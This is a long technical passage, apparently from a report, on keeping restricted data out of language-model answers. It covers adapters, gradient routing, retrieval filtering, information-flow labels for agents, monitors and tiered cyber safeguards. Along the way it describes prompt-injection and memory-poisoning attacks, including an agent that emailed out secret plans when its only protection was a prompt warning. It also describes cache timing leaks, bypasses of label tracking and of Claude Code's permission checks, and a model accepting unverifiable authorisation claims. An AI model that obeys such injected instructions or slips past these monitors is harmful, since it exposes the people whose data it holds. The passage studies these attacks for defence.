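An implementation can still contain mistakes, so Jayaraman and colleagues devised two tests for auditors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five public datasets, each divided into domains.

The Domain Distinguishability Index measures whether an auditor can tell which domain is active. The auditor switches on one domain, then shows the model training texts from that domain and from another. If the right adapter is on, the model should predict its own domain's texts better. A score of 1 means that the auditor can separate the two sets of texts perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The simplest version of the test, which uses only how well the model predicts each text, gave these scores with one domain active:

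| Dataset | Content | Domains | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Biological, chemical and cyber weapons | 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 3 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| RCV1 | Reuters news articles | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PubMedQA | Medical articles | 10 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

A stronger version, which compares the model with a reference model, raised both PubMedQA scores to 1.00.

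The Utility Gap Index measures how much worse the model performs on a domain's questions when a different domain's adapter is on. These gaps were smaller. With one active domain, the largest gap in exact-answer accuracy was about 0.50, on SimpleQA. On PubMedQA the gaps were close to zero, because a program had divided a single collection of similar articles into artificial domains. With two active domains, Llama's accuracy gaps depended heavily on how the system combined the adapters:

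| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

A small gap can occur without any leak of restricted information, because the permitted adapters may have become less useful in combination, or the other domain's adapter may contain enough general material to answer. A high distinguishability score shows that the system has switched on the right adapter, but it does not measure how much an unauthorised user could find out. In ordinary privacy research, a high score on such a test is a bad sign because outsiders can tell what a model was trained on. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) follow this interpretation in *PermDoRA*, where they treat a score of about 0.65 from their own adapters as a sign of weak privacy and do not claim strict isolation.

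They also tried to fix the interference between merged adapters. A common explanation is that the adapters change the model's weights in overlapping directions, so they tested a merging rule that accounts for those directions. It did no better than plain averaging. With two SimpleQA domains merged, both rules scored about 0.5 per cent with Llama and 1.2 per cent with Mistral. They suspect that the interference arises later, in the calculations the adapters share.

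Splitting the data can reduce accuracy even when a user needs only one domain. On new SimpleQA questions, Llama with a separate adapter for each of the ten domains gave the exact answer 2 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a single adapter trained on all ten. On three of the other datasets, the difference was smaller or absent.

### Choosing one adapter for each question

If adapters work badly together, a system can instead pick the best one for each question. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trained one adapter per group of documents and used a separate program to rank the adapters by how well they matched the question. The program skips any adapter the user has no right to use. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a hospital finance employee both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist gets an answer based on patients' payments,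 while the finance employee's draws on payroll and supplies.

They tested this on pages from 21 websites, with each site as a group. The model saw the first half of a page from its training data and had to predict the second half. These are the perplexities with and without access to the right site's adapter:

| Model | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
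| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

The program ranked the right adapter first for 69 to 81 per cent of pages, depending on the model. When the system instead averaged the top two adapters, perplexity rose to between 14 and 35 for three of the models and to 588 for Gemma. Jayaraman and colleagues had similar trouble with Activate.

Separate adapters also make deletion easier. If a patient withdraws consent, the clinic can remove the record and retrain one adapter, which in these experiments had less than 0.1 per cent as many weights as the base model.

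### DOMBA: two models that must agree

Adapters prevent the clerk's assistant from learning anything from clinical notes, including harmless things such as how the clinic's staff write. DOMBA is meant to keep that general knowledge while suppressing the secrets. Segal and colleagues divide the access levels into two groups that share no secrets and train a model on each group's data. A secret then appears in only one model's training data, while common vocabulary and style appear in both. When the models generate text together, a word can become likely only if neither model gives it a very low probability.

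For each access level, the method also fine-tunes the model from the opposite group on that level's documents. Both models then contain the information that a user at that level is allowed to see.

Suppose Model 1 learned from psychiatric notes that Mr X takes lithium, and Model 2 did not. Both have to continue the sentence "Mr X takes", and for simplicity there are only four possible words. DOMBA first divides each word's probability by the geometric mean of all the probabilities in that model, which is the fourth root of their product. For Model 1 the mean is 10.5 per cent and for Model 2 it is 16.3 per cent. The results are called relative probabilities. DOMBA then takes the smaller of the two for each word and rescales these numbers so that they add up to 100 per cent:

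| Word | Model 1 | Model 2 | Relative, Model 1 | Relative, Model 2 | Smaller | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lithium | 84.2% | 2.0% | 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 7.7% |
| aspirin | 5.3% | 32.7% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 30.8% |
| ibuprofen | 5.3% | 32.7% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 30.8% |
| insulin | 5.3% | 32.7% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 30.8% |

An ordinary average of the two models' probabilities would give lithium 43 per cent. DOMBA can also use other averages, as long as the result never exceeds a fixed multiple of the smaller probability. The harmonic mean, for instance, is never more than twice as large.

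The guarantee concerns what Segal and colleagues call exposure, which is a word's relative probability in one model divided by its relative probability in another. Model 1 exposes "lithium" 64-fold compared with Model 2, since 8 / 0.125 = 64. For the combined model, they prove that no word's exposure over either original model can exceed

λ × (the geometric mean of 1/*m* over all words),

where *m* is the number in the "smaller" column, and λ is 1 for the minimum. In the example, this is the fourth root of 8 × 2 × 2 × 2, or about 2.8. They also prove that no other way of combining the two models could achieve a lower limit.

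Even with a limit of 2.8, the combined model outputs "lithium" 7.7 per cent of the time, while Model 2 alone would output it 2 per cent of the time. A clerk who collected a few hundred answers about Mr X, and as many about other patients, might notice the difference. The limit also rises where the two models' predictions differ for many words.

DOMBA lost little quality in tests, with a perplexity of 16.9 for recipes and 42.5 for reviews, close to those of one model trained on everything. Segal and colleagues then simulated an attacker who tries to tell secret ingredients and cast members' names from decoys. The attacker scored 0.54 and 0.62 against DOMBA, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 against the single model, where guessing would score 0.5. The highest exposure they observed with DOMBA was 4.69, while an ordinary average of two models reached 13 billion. They used a 2018 language model with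 117 million parameters, because a recent one might already contain information about the films. DOMBA runs two models for every answer, which takes more computation than running one.

The bigger problem for a clinic is finding two groups of documents that share no secrets. Segal and colleagues think most organisations can find such groups because their documents cover diverse topics. But a patient's diagnosis may appear in the psychiatric notes, a letter to the family doctor, a prescription and an insurance claim. All four kinds of document would have to go into the same group, which might leave little for the other.

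### Experts trained by different owners

Adapters may also be too small to hold everything an organisation wants a model to learn. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger removable parts. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains several networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token.

Normally a developer trains all the experts together on pooled data. With FlexOlmo, each data owner receives a copy of a public model and uses only its own data to train one new expert alongside the frozen public one. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, the experts work reasonably well with each other. Each expert has its own router entry, so adding or removing an expert means adding or removing that entry.

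Shi and colleagues tried this with a public model and seven other datasets, including news, code and academic papers, which stood in for private collections. The combined model had 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active at a time. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained without data restrictions scored 46.3 with the same computation, and 51.5 with twice the computation and all the data. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected other tasks.

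One optional step slightly weakens the separation. After combining the experts, Shi and colleagues adjusted the router's entries together, using public texts that resembled each private dataset. An expert could therefore still slightly influence the other entries after its removal. Without this step the average was 51.3, so an organisation that wants a strict guarantee loses little by skipping it.

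Data owners also have to share their expert's weights, which might reveal some of its training data. To test this, Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether any of ten attempts reproduced the continuation almost exactly. A public model that had never seen the documents did so for 0.1 per cent of them, a model trained on them for 1.6 per cent, and FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert for 0.7 per cent. The researchers recommend training the expert with differential privacy if the data is sensitive.

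Later work makes such models easier to maintain. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), replacing an old programming expert with a better one raised programming scores by 16.5 points and left scores in other subjects almost unchanged. *FlexMoRE* (2026) explores experts of different sizes.

### Steering knowledge into removable parts

All these designs need someone to sort the data before training, and if a document is sorted incorrectly, the wrong weights are trained on it. Another approach is to train one model on all the data but control which weights each example can change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this method. During training, each example produces a gradient, which is a list of how much to adjust every weight. Gradient routing sets parts of that list to zero so that an example about virology, for instance, changes only the weights reserved for virology. After training,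 the developer can switch those weights off.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only these reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles could change every part of the model.

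They did this because labels are often wrong. Their main finding, which concerns such errors, comes from a separate test in which they trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the restricted subject, and they left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also changes mostly those weights, an effect that researchers call absorption.

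To test whether their method had really removed the biology knowledge, Shilov and colleagues also trained the model on biology again. It needed 350 steps to catch up with an ordinary model, as many as a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed 50. Their method used about 5 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability.

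That method gives two versions of a model, with and without the restricted subject. Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects with GRAM, which adds a small module for each subject to every layer. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. One training run produced about the same results as five separately trained models. Switching on several modules at once did not make the model worse, whereas LoRA adapters again interfered with each other.

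When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, GRAM did much better than filtered data or LoRA adapters. They measured what a model still knew about a removed subject as the share of normal training that would make it equally good at predicting text on that subject. The figure was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both of the other methods. General knowledge of language accounts for much of the 0.60. In a test with children's stories and complete labels, a model that had never seen a topic still scored 0.65 on it.

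The separation improved with size in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the improvement continues in the far larger models that companies sell, or that the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

However, GRAM does not satisfy Jayaraman and colleagues' definition. In the 800-million-parameter test, half of the batches on restricted subjects also changed the shared weights, because this made the modules work better. Even in Shilov and colleagues' stricter version, the ordinary weights learn from many articles while the reserved ones are active, so restricted text can affect them indirectly. Both methods may be good enough to limit a broad ability such as virology. But to protect Mr X's diagnosis with either method, the clinic would have to rely on test results, whereas separate adapters give it a proof.

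### What separate weights do not protect

Even the proof covers only text that is labelled correctly. If a nurse pastes a line from a psychiatric note into a billing comment, the billing adapter is trained on that line, and the clerk may receive it in an answer that counts as relevant. Automatic sorting also misses some restricted text and flags some harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite the classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which found 98 per cent of hazardous biology texts, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Absorption helps when restricted text forms a recognisable subject, such as Spanish or virology, but there is less reason to expect it for a single sentence about a patient in a bill.

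A fact can also properly belong to several domains. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model in which each source has its own pattern of removable neurons. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one Wikipedia article, the model largely lost the facts that appeared only in that article but kept the facts it shared with other articles. The clerk's adapter may still let her infer a diagnosis from data she is allowed to see, such as the lithium charges.

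Separate adapters also leave a gap in the original weights, which every user's answers depend on. If the clinic first fine-tunes a common model on all its records and then adds adapters, the adapters protect nothing the common model has already learned. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues' design includes a shared adapter beneath the separate ones, which is safe only if every user may see everything in it. Public models can be a problem too, since their makers rarely publish the full training data. Jayaraman and colleagues did not know whether Llama and Mistral had already been trained on the Reuters articles. They could only infer from the models' poor initial predictions that the models had not been trained on the articles or had not retained them. Withholding an adapter also doesn't remove abilities the public model already has, such as exploiting software flaws.

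Adapters suit a few large groups of records whose permissions rarely change. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not scale well beyond a handful of domains and does not support deep, overlapping hierarchies. The clinic could keep one adapter for billing and another for clinical notes. But each patient may see only their own record, so 10,000 patients would require 10,000 more adapters, and the clinic would have to retrain one after every appointment.

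## Filtering documents and tracking labels outside the model

A search system can apply a different permission to every document, which would be impractical with adapters. The clinic can use one model whose weights contain no restricted information, store its records outside the model, and answer each question by fetching only the records that user may see. When a clerk changes jobs, the clinic edits her permissions without retraining anything.

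### One question, from login to answer

Suppose the clerk asks why the clinic charged Mr X $180 in March.

1. The login system checks who she is and attaches her identity to the question.
2. A permission service looks up what she may read, which is billing records and the appointment calendar.
3. A search program looks for relevant passages, but only in those records.
4. The system puts what it finds, such as an invoice and a price list, into the model's input along with her question.
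5. The model answers that the invoice covers two blood tests at $90 each.

If a doctor asks the same question, the same model may also receive a psychiatrist's note ordering the tests, so it can explain what they were for. The clerk can't get this explanation by rephrasing her question, because the note never enters the model's input when she asks.

### Filtering before or after the search

In step 3 the system removes restricted documents before it searches. It could instead search everything, take the ten best matches and then delete those the clerk may not see. Filtering after the search is easier to add to an existing search engine, but it can leave the model with too few documents. If eight of the ten matches are psychiatric notes, the model receives only two documents, even if many useful invoices ranked just below the top ten.

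Filtering the results after the search can also leak what the hidden documents say. Suppose the clerk, who can't read psychiatric notes, searches for "Mr X lithium" and the screen lists the sources she is allowed to see from the ten best matches. If no psychiatric note mentions lithium, the matches are mostly letters and bills, and she sees nine of them. If several notes mention it, they take most of the ten places and she sees three. She can repeat the search with other drugs and compare the numbers to work out which drugs the notes probably mention.

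Filtering first avoids this, but the ranking can still depend on restricted documents. Many search programs give rare words more weight, for example log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is how many contain the word. If the program counts psychiatric notes, every new note about lithium slightly lowers the weight of "lithium" and may change the order of the clerk's results. A strict system calculates these weights only from documents the user may see, or keeps a separate index for each security domain.

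### Letting the database enforce its own rules

Many answers come from tables, so the model has to write a database query. The clinic can run that query under the clerk's own credentials. Suppose she persuades the model to write

`SELECT note FROM psychiatric_notes WHERE patient = 'Mr X'`

The database engine rejects the request because it comes from the clerk, who has no right to that table. It does so whether she tricked the model or the model made a mistake.

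Database engines can also restrict rows. An administrator writes one rule that lets each patient see only rows with their own patient number. If Mr X asks for his appointments and the model requests the whole table, the engine returns only his. The engine also gives the same empty result for a hidden row as for one that does not exist, so the result does not reveal whether the row exists.

This protection disappears if the assistant connects through one account with broad access. Applications often reuse open connections to save time, so the system must set the user's identity before each query and clear it afterwards. Otherwise the clerk's query may run on a connection that still has a doctor's rights.

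The engine checks each query separately, so users can still work out Dodd's salary by subtraction unless the organisation adds an auditor or noise.

### Why filtering gives noninterference

Let *D* be the documents the clerk may see, *R* the restricted ones and *q* her question. The search program uses only *D* and *q*. The model then chooses its words with probabilities that depend on its weights, its standing instructions, the clerk's conversation so far, *q* and the passages found. If none of these depends on *R*, then for any other set of restricted documents *R*′,

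P(answer | *D*, *R*, *q*) = P(answer | *D*, *R*′, *q*).

This is noninterference for the content of restricted documents. It holds for any number of questions of any kind, even if the clerk can easily manipulate the model. Doctors can still affect the clerk's answers by writing in records she is allowed to read, such as the calendar.

The equation fails if restricted material reaches the answer by another route, most obviously through the model's weights. If the clinic has fine-tuned the model on psychiatric notes, filtering the documents does not remove what the model learned from those notes. The same applies to the smaller model that many search programs use to judge which passages are relevant.

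Filtering also depends on correct permissions. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes how permissions go wrong without any attacker: people change teams, records of who may see what go out of date, and staff reconfigure agents without reviewing their access. A search index adds to the risk because it is a copy and can be out of date. If a doctor restricts a letter at noon and the index updates at midnight, the clerk can still find the letter until then. Old conversations are also copies, so a doctor who moves to another department may still have passages in hers that she is no longer allowed to see.

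Information can also leak through shared memory. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, found that the shared memory of OpenClaw, a personal agent that people use through messaging apps, let information pass between people who should have been kept apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious web page or document could plant instructions in the app's saved memories, causing the app to send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker. A clinic that lets its assistant keep notes therefore needs separate notes for each access level.

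Caches can leak in two ways. Some systems store finished answers and reuse them for similar questions, so the clerk could receive an answer written for a doctor. Others store the calculations a model has done on the beginning of an input. When a new input begins with the same text, the model skips those calculations and starts its answer sooner. If doctors and clerks share this cache, the clerk can send a guess at how a doctor's input began and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent the same text, and she can extend her guess a little at a time. She has to reproduce the text exactly, before the cache discards it, but standard forms and templates make that easier. The clinic can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each access level, though the model will then have to repeat some calculations.

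### Labels for agents that combine sources

Filtering controls what the model reads, but not where its output goes. A doctor's AI assistant may be allowed to read a psychiatric note and an invoice, and then email a summary of both to a clerk who isn't allowed to see the note. To prevent this, a system can label every piece of data and track the labels as the agent works.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use labels that list who may read the data. Data derived from several documents may be read only by people who may read all of them. In the clinic, doctors and psychiatrists may read the note, and doctors and clerks may read the invoice, so only doctors may read the summary. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the general rule that derived data carries the "join" of its sources' labels, which is the least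 restrictive label that is at least as strict as each of them. *Flowsh* (2026) lets data leave the system only if every recipient may read it.

A model mixes everything in its input, so it is safest to assume that its output depends on all of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the sources once they are mixed as an open research problem. Costa and colleagues mention one partial solution, in which the system identifies the messages that influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again using only those messages.

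An ordinary program should keep and check the labels, because attackers can exploit even a 1 per cent error rate in a model's decisions, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Palumbo and colleagues tested a GPT-4.1-mini agent that could read files marked from Unclassified to Top Secret and send emails. A document it had to summarise contained hidden instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent sent the plans in all five trials when its only protection was a warning in its prompt, and in none when a monitoring program enforced Bell and LaPadula's two rules. With the monitor, it still completed the harmless task every time.

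A monitor can stop only what passes through it. Claude Code, a programming agent, once required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which attackers could use to send out passwords and keys. In a test that Tallam cites, 37 per cent of the actions that changed something bypassed Claude Code's permission classifier because they were file edits.

### How labels accumulate

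A doctor asks the assistant to summarise Mr X's psychiatric notes, then to tell the clerk that Room 4 is free. The notes are still in the conversation, so the message to the clerk carries their label and the system blocks it. Labels get stricter with every source and never relax by themselves, the problem Anderson described for military systems. The doctor can start a new conversation, but the assistant then loses the context of the old one.

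Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, is designed to keep restricted data out of the conversation. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores it under a name such as "note_1" and shows the model only the name. The model doesn't have to read note_1 to have FIDES send it to another psychiatrist, so the conversation keeps its old label. If the task requires reading the note, FIDES can give it to a second model that has no tools and store that model's answer under a new name.

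Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. Some runs also contain prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Systems like FIDES therefore track trust as well as secrecy, and block important actions if untrusted text might have influenced them. FIDES stopped every attack that its rules covered. These are the shares of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

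| Setting | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent, labels checked | FIDES, labels checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES recovered part of what the plain agent lost in three of the settings. It did worse in travel because GPT-4o had trouble working with the stored names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, so current models would probably lose less.

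### What the systems guarantee

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that restricted data does not flow directly into anything a lower-access user can see. The guarantee does not cover timing or what people can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent reads a patient's chart and emails the clerk only when the patient has HIV, the arrival of an email reveals the diagnosis even if it doesn't mention HIV. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive for agents, because it would in effect forbid any visible action after the agent had read something restricted.

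Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a stronger result in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation carries a label. Their theorem compares two situations that differ only in material an observer is not allowed to see. The probabilities of what the observer sees can differ between the two situations only because some runs do not finish, for example because the system blocked them. The statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average of the two chances of not finishing. If the agent fails to finish 2 per cent of the time in one situation and 4 per cent in the other, the distance is at most 3 per cent.

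The theorem covers code that the model writes while it works and assumes nothing about how the model behaves. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and it applies to the same program that runs the agent. They still have to assume that someone has labelled the sources correctly and put checks on the tools that send information out.

They also show how easily label tracking goes wrong without such a proof. CaMeL, an earlier system, raised a variable's label only when a program changed the variable. An attacker could make a program set a flag to "yes" and change it to "no" only if an account balance was low. If the balance was high, the flag stayed unchanged and kept its public label, so the program could email it out. The part of CaMeL that restarted blocked programs was also outside its label tracking, so an attacker could learn one yes-or-no fact from each attempt and identify one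 balance out of a million in twenty attempts.

A third system, *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), is designed for agents that keep results between requests. The model writes a complete plan before the agent reads anything, and a program checks the labels through every step and branch. A stored result keeps its label, so a summary of a psychiatric note is still restricted a week later. A rejection depends only on the plan, the labels and the rules, so, like Audit Expert's refusals, it does not depend on the secret contents of the documents.

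The three groups used different models and settings, so the completion rates are only roughly comparable:

| System | Test and model | Tasks completed without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 50–65% by setting | 41–59% |
| CaMeL | Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% |
| Agent written in LLMbda | Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | Checks always on | 75% |
| SPA | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4-nano | 53% | 29% |
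| SPA | Tasks split over several requests | 63% | 35% |

The LLMbda agent did better partly because it could mark selected untrusted data as trusted, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Without endorsement, its completion rate fell from 75 to 63 per cent with one model and from 65 to 54 per cent with another. Endorsement also let through the only two successful attacks in 1,296 runs. The proof shows that endorsement cannot expose secrets, because it changes only the trust part of a label.

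These losses come mostly from rules that restrict the use of untrusted text. Girrens and Wang attribute SPA's losses mainly to plans that passed untrusted text to important tools. In FIDES's travel tasks, many tools could use untrusted text as long as they did not expose confidential data, and the plain agent lost no tasks to label checks. A clinic that used labels only to keep staff within their access levels might therefore lose fewer tasks, but none of these tests measured the effect of access rules alone.

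### Authorised release

Some restricted information has to be shared. For example, an employer needs to know when Mr X can return to work, and the answer depends on his psychiatric notes. Under the label rules, only his doctors may read that answer, so someone with authority must make an exception.

In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) ties each exception to an exact message, an exact recipient and particular versions of the sources. Suppose a psychiatrist approves sending "Mr X can return to work on Monday" to his employer. The system sends that sentence once and then cancels the approval. If the assistant changes a word or the address, it has to ask again. The notes keep their labels, so the approval does not make the next summary easier to release.

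The psychiatrist can judge only what she notices, and Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many approval requests get tired and stop reading them properly. A system can reduce this danger through what *Flowsh* calls robust declassification, which means releasing restricted data only if nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision. A hidden instruction in a patient's email then cannot trigger the release.

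FIDES can also treat short answers more leniently than free text, because a yes or no carries only one bit of information. This works well for limiting prompt injections, since an attacker can do little with one word, but it protects medical secrets poorly, because "Does Mr X have HIV?" also has a one-word answer. Garby and colleagues add that when such an answer gets through, the record doesn't show whether it was an intended release or a leak.

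### Permitted documents that reveal a secret together

In the case of the Thursday appointments, the clerk learns who has HIV even though the filters and labels work perfectly. The label on a summary of the calendar and the timetable lists everyone who may read both documents, including her. Combining labels can never exclude someone who is allowed to read every source.

Designers of multilevel databases, which hold records at several classification levels, faced this problem in the 1980s. A common example was an intelligence agency's telephone directory. Each entry was harmless, but the whole directory showed how many people worked in each department. The agency could classify the directory more highly than its entries, or limit how many entries one person could look up, but people could still collect entries slowly or share them. Another remedy was to restrict the link between two facts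 and leave the facts open. The Chinese Wall rule, published in 1989 for financial firms, based access on what a consultant had already read, so someone who had read one bank's files could no longer read a competitor's.

Agents make such combinations easier because they search many sources and combine what they find. Tallam, who works for the software company Kamiwaza AI, calls this problem aggregation inference. He cites a study in which agents with web search identified people from anonymised interviews by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps. In another study, attacks split legitimate requests into harmless subtasks that together broke security policy. They succeeded 71 per cent of the time across 14 business scenarios, but only one of the four kinds of attack behind that figure combined identifying details.

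A monitor that records history could block some combinations. Palumbo and colleagues' program keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to any later one that it may have influenced. Before the agent acts, the program follows the arrows back and applies written rules such as

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This rule blocks action *a* if *a* sends something outside and its history contains both untrusted text and secret data. The clinic could write a rule in the same form to block any reply to the clerk whose history contains both the names of the Thursday patients and the purpose of the hour.

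The monitor, called PCAS in an earlier version of the work, raised agents' compliance with written policies from 48 to 93 per cent. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) adds that no agent broke a rule in the monitored runs. In a later test, agents researching drug safety needed a supervisor's approval before they consulted a database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs without the monitor and none with it. Their conclusions were correct in every run, with or without the monitor.

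These results show that a program enforces rules more reliably than a prompt does, but they don't show that anyone has written the right rules for combinations of documents. Tallam credits PCAS with checking each retrieval and keeping a record, but not with solving aggregation. A collection of 10,000 documents contains almost 50 million pairs, and it takes three or more documents to reveal some secrets.

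The monitor must also check the right actions and keep a long enough history. When Palumbo and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo, it did not check the text of the agent's final reply, and the few attacks that still succeeded did so through that text. For the clinic, the reply to the clerk is the main thing to check. If she asks for the names on Monday and the purpose of the hour on Tuesday, a monitor that keeps no history between conversations allows both. To catch this, the monitor needs the same pooled history as a query auditor and the same assumptions about what she already knows.

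If the clinic can identify a dangerous link, it can often remove it. For example, the timetable could call the Thursday hour "Clinic B", and only doctors could open the page that explains what Clinic B treats. The clerk could still book and phone every patient. The clinic would also have to replace the drug's name in the lithium charges, since the name is the clue, but the insurer may require it on the bill.

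## One model with different safeguards for verified users

A developer can keep a document from some users by leaving it out of the model's input, but an ability, such as breaking into computer systems, is spread through the weights and can't be withheld this way. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the people who defend those systems need the ability too. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep the ability in their models and try to control who can use it.

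### Anthropic's three tiers

In 2025, Anthropic already let some users work without its output filters after checking their organisations by hand. In spring 2026 it ran two larger programmes. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models for cybersecurity, and the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams weaker safeguards on other Claude models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged them, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The help page Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

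| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
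| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its registration number and describes its security work. For the Red Team tier, a company's own testing team must also document the company's security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of skill, such as professional certificates. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government. It also considers whether an applicant might pass the ability on or be forced to share it, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

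Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and causing physical damage. Every tier also keeps the safeguards on biology, which a separate programme relaxes for life scientists. A penetration tester and a virologist can therefore each have access that the other lacks.

In larger organisations, an administrator assigns the tier to a role or a workspace, so the user can't gain it by persuading the model. This is a sensible precaution, since Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify.

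### Which users share the same weights

Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users, have identical weights. They differ in their safeguards, and the verification programme adjusts those by tier. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. Anthropic explained how they work when it launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026:

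1. A user sends Fable a request.
2. The classifiers check whether it concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model.
3. If they find nothing, Fable answers.
4. If they flag the request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the system informs the user.

Anthropic relaxes some of the checks in step 2 for verified users. The model itself may still refuse a request, so these users sometimes get refusals for work their tier allows.

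When the classifiers flag a request, a model with different weights answers it, so the user gets nothing that only Fable can do. Fable answers any request they miss with its full capabilities, so the protection depends on how often the classifiers permit requests they should have flagged.

OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted a model named GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April 2026. The separate name does not prove the weights are different, since Fable and Mythos are two names for one model.

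The US government took a blunter approach in June. At its request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Everyone else had to use other models, whatever their purpose. OpenAI described the restriction as temporary and objected to making it the norm.

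Earlier that month, a government directive had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. They were still unavailable two weeks later but have since returned. To block only foreign nationals, a provider would need to know each user's nationality.

These releases therefore differ in what separates approved users from the rest:

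| Release | Who has the restricted access | Does everyone else use the same weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted users | Yes, through Fable 5.1, unless a classifier intervenes |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Verified defenders | Not established |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, at first | About 20 approved customers | No |

### How well the classifiers work

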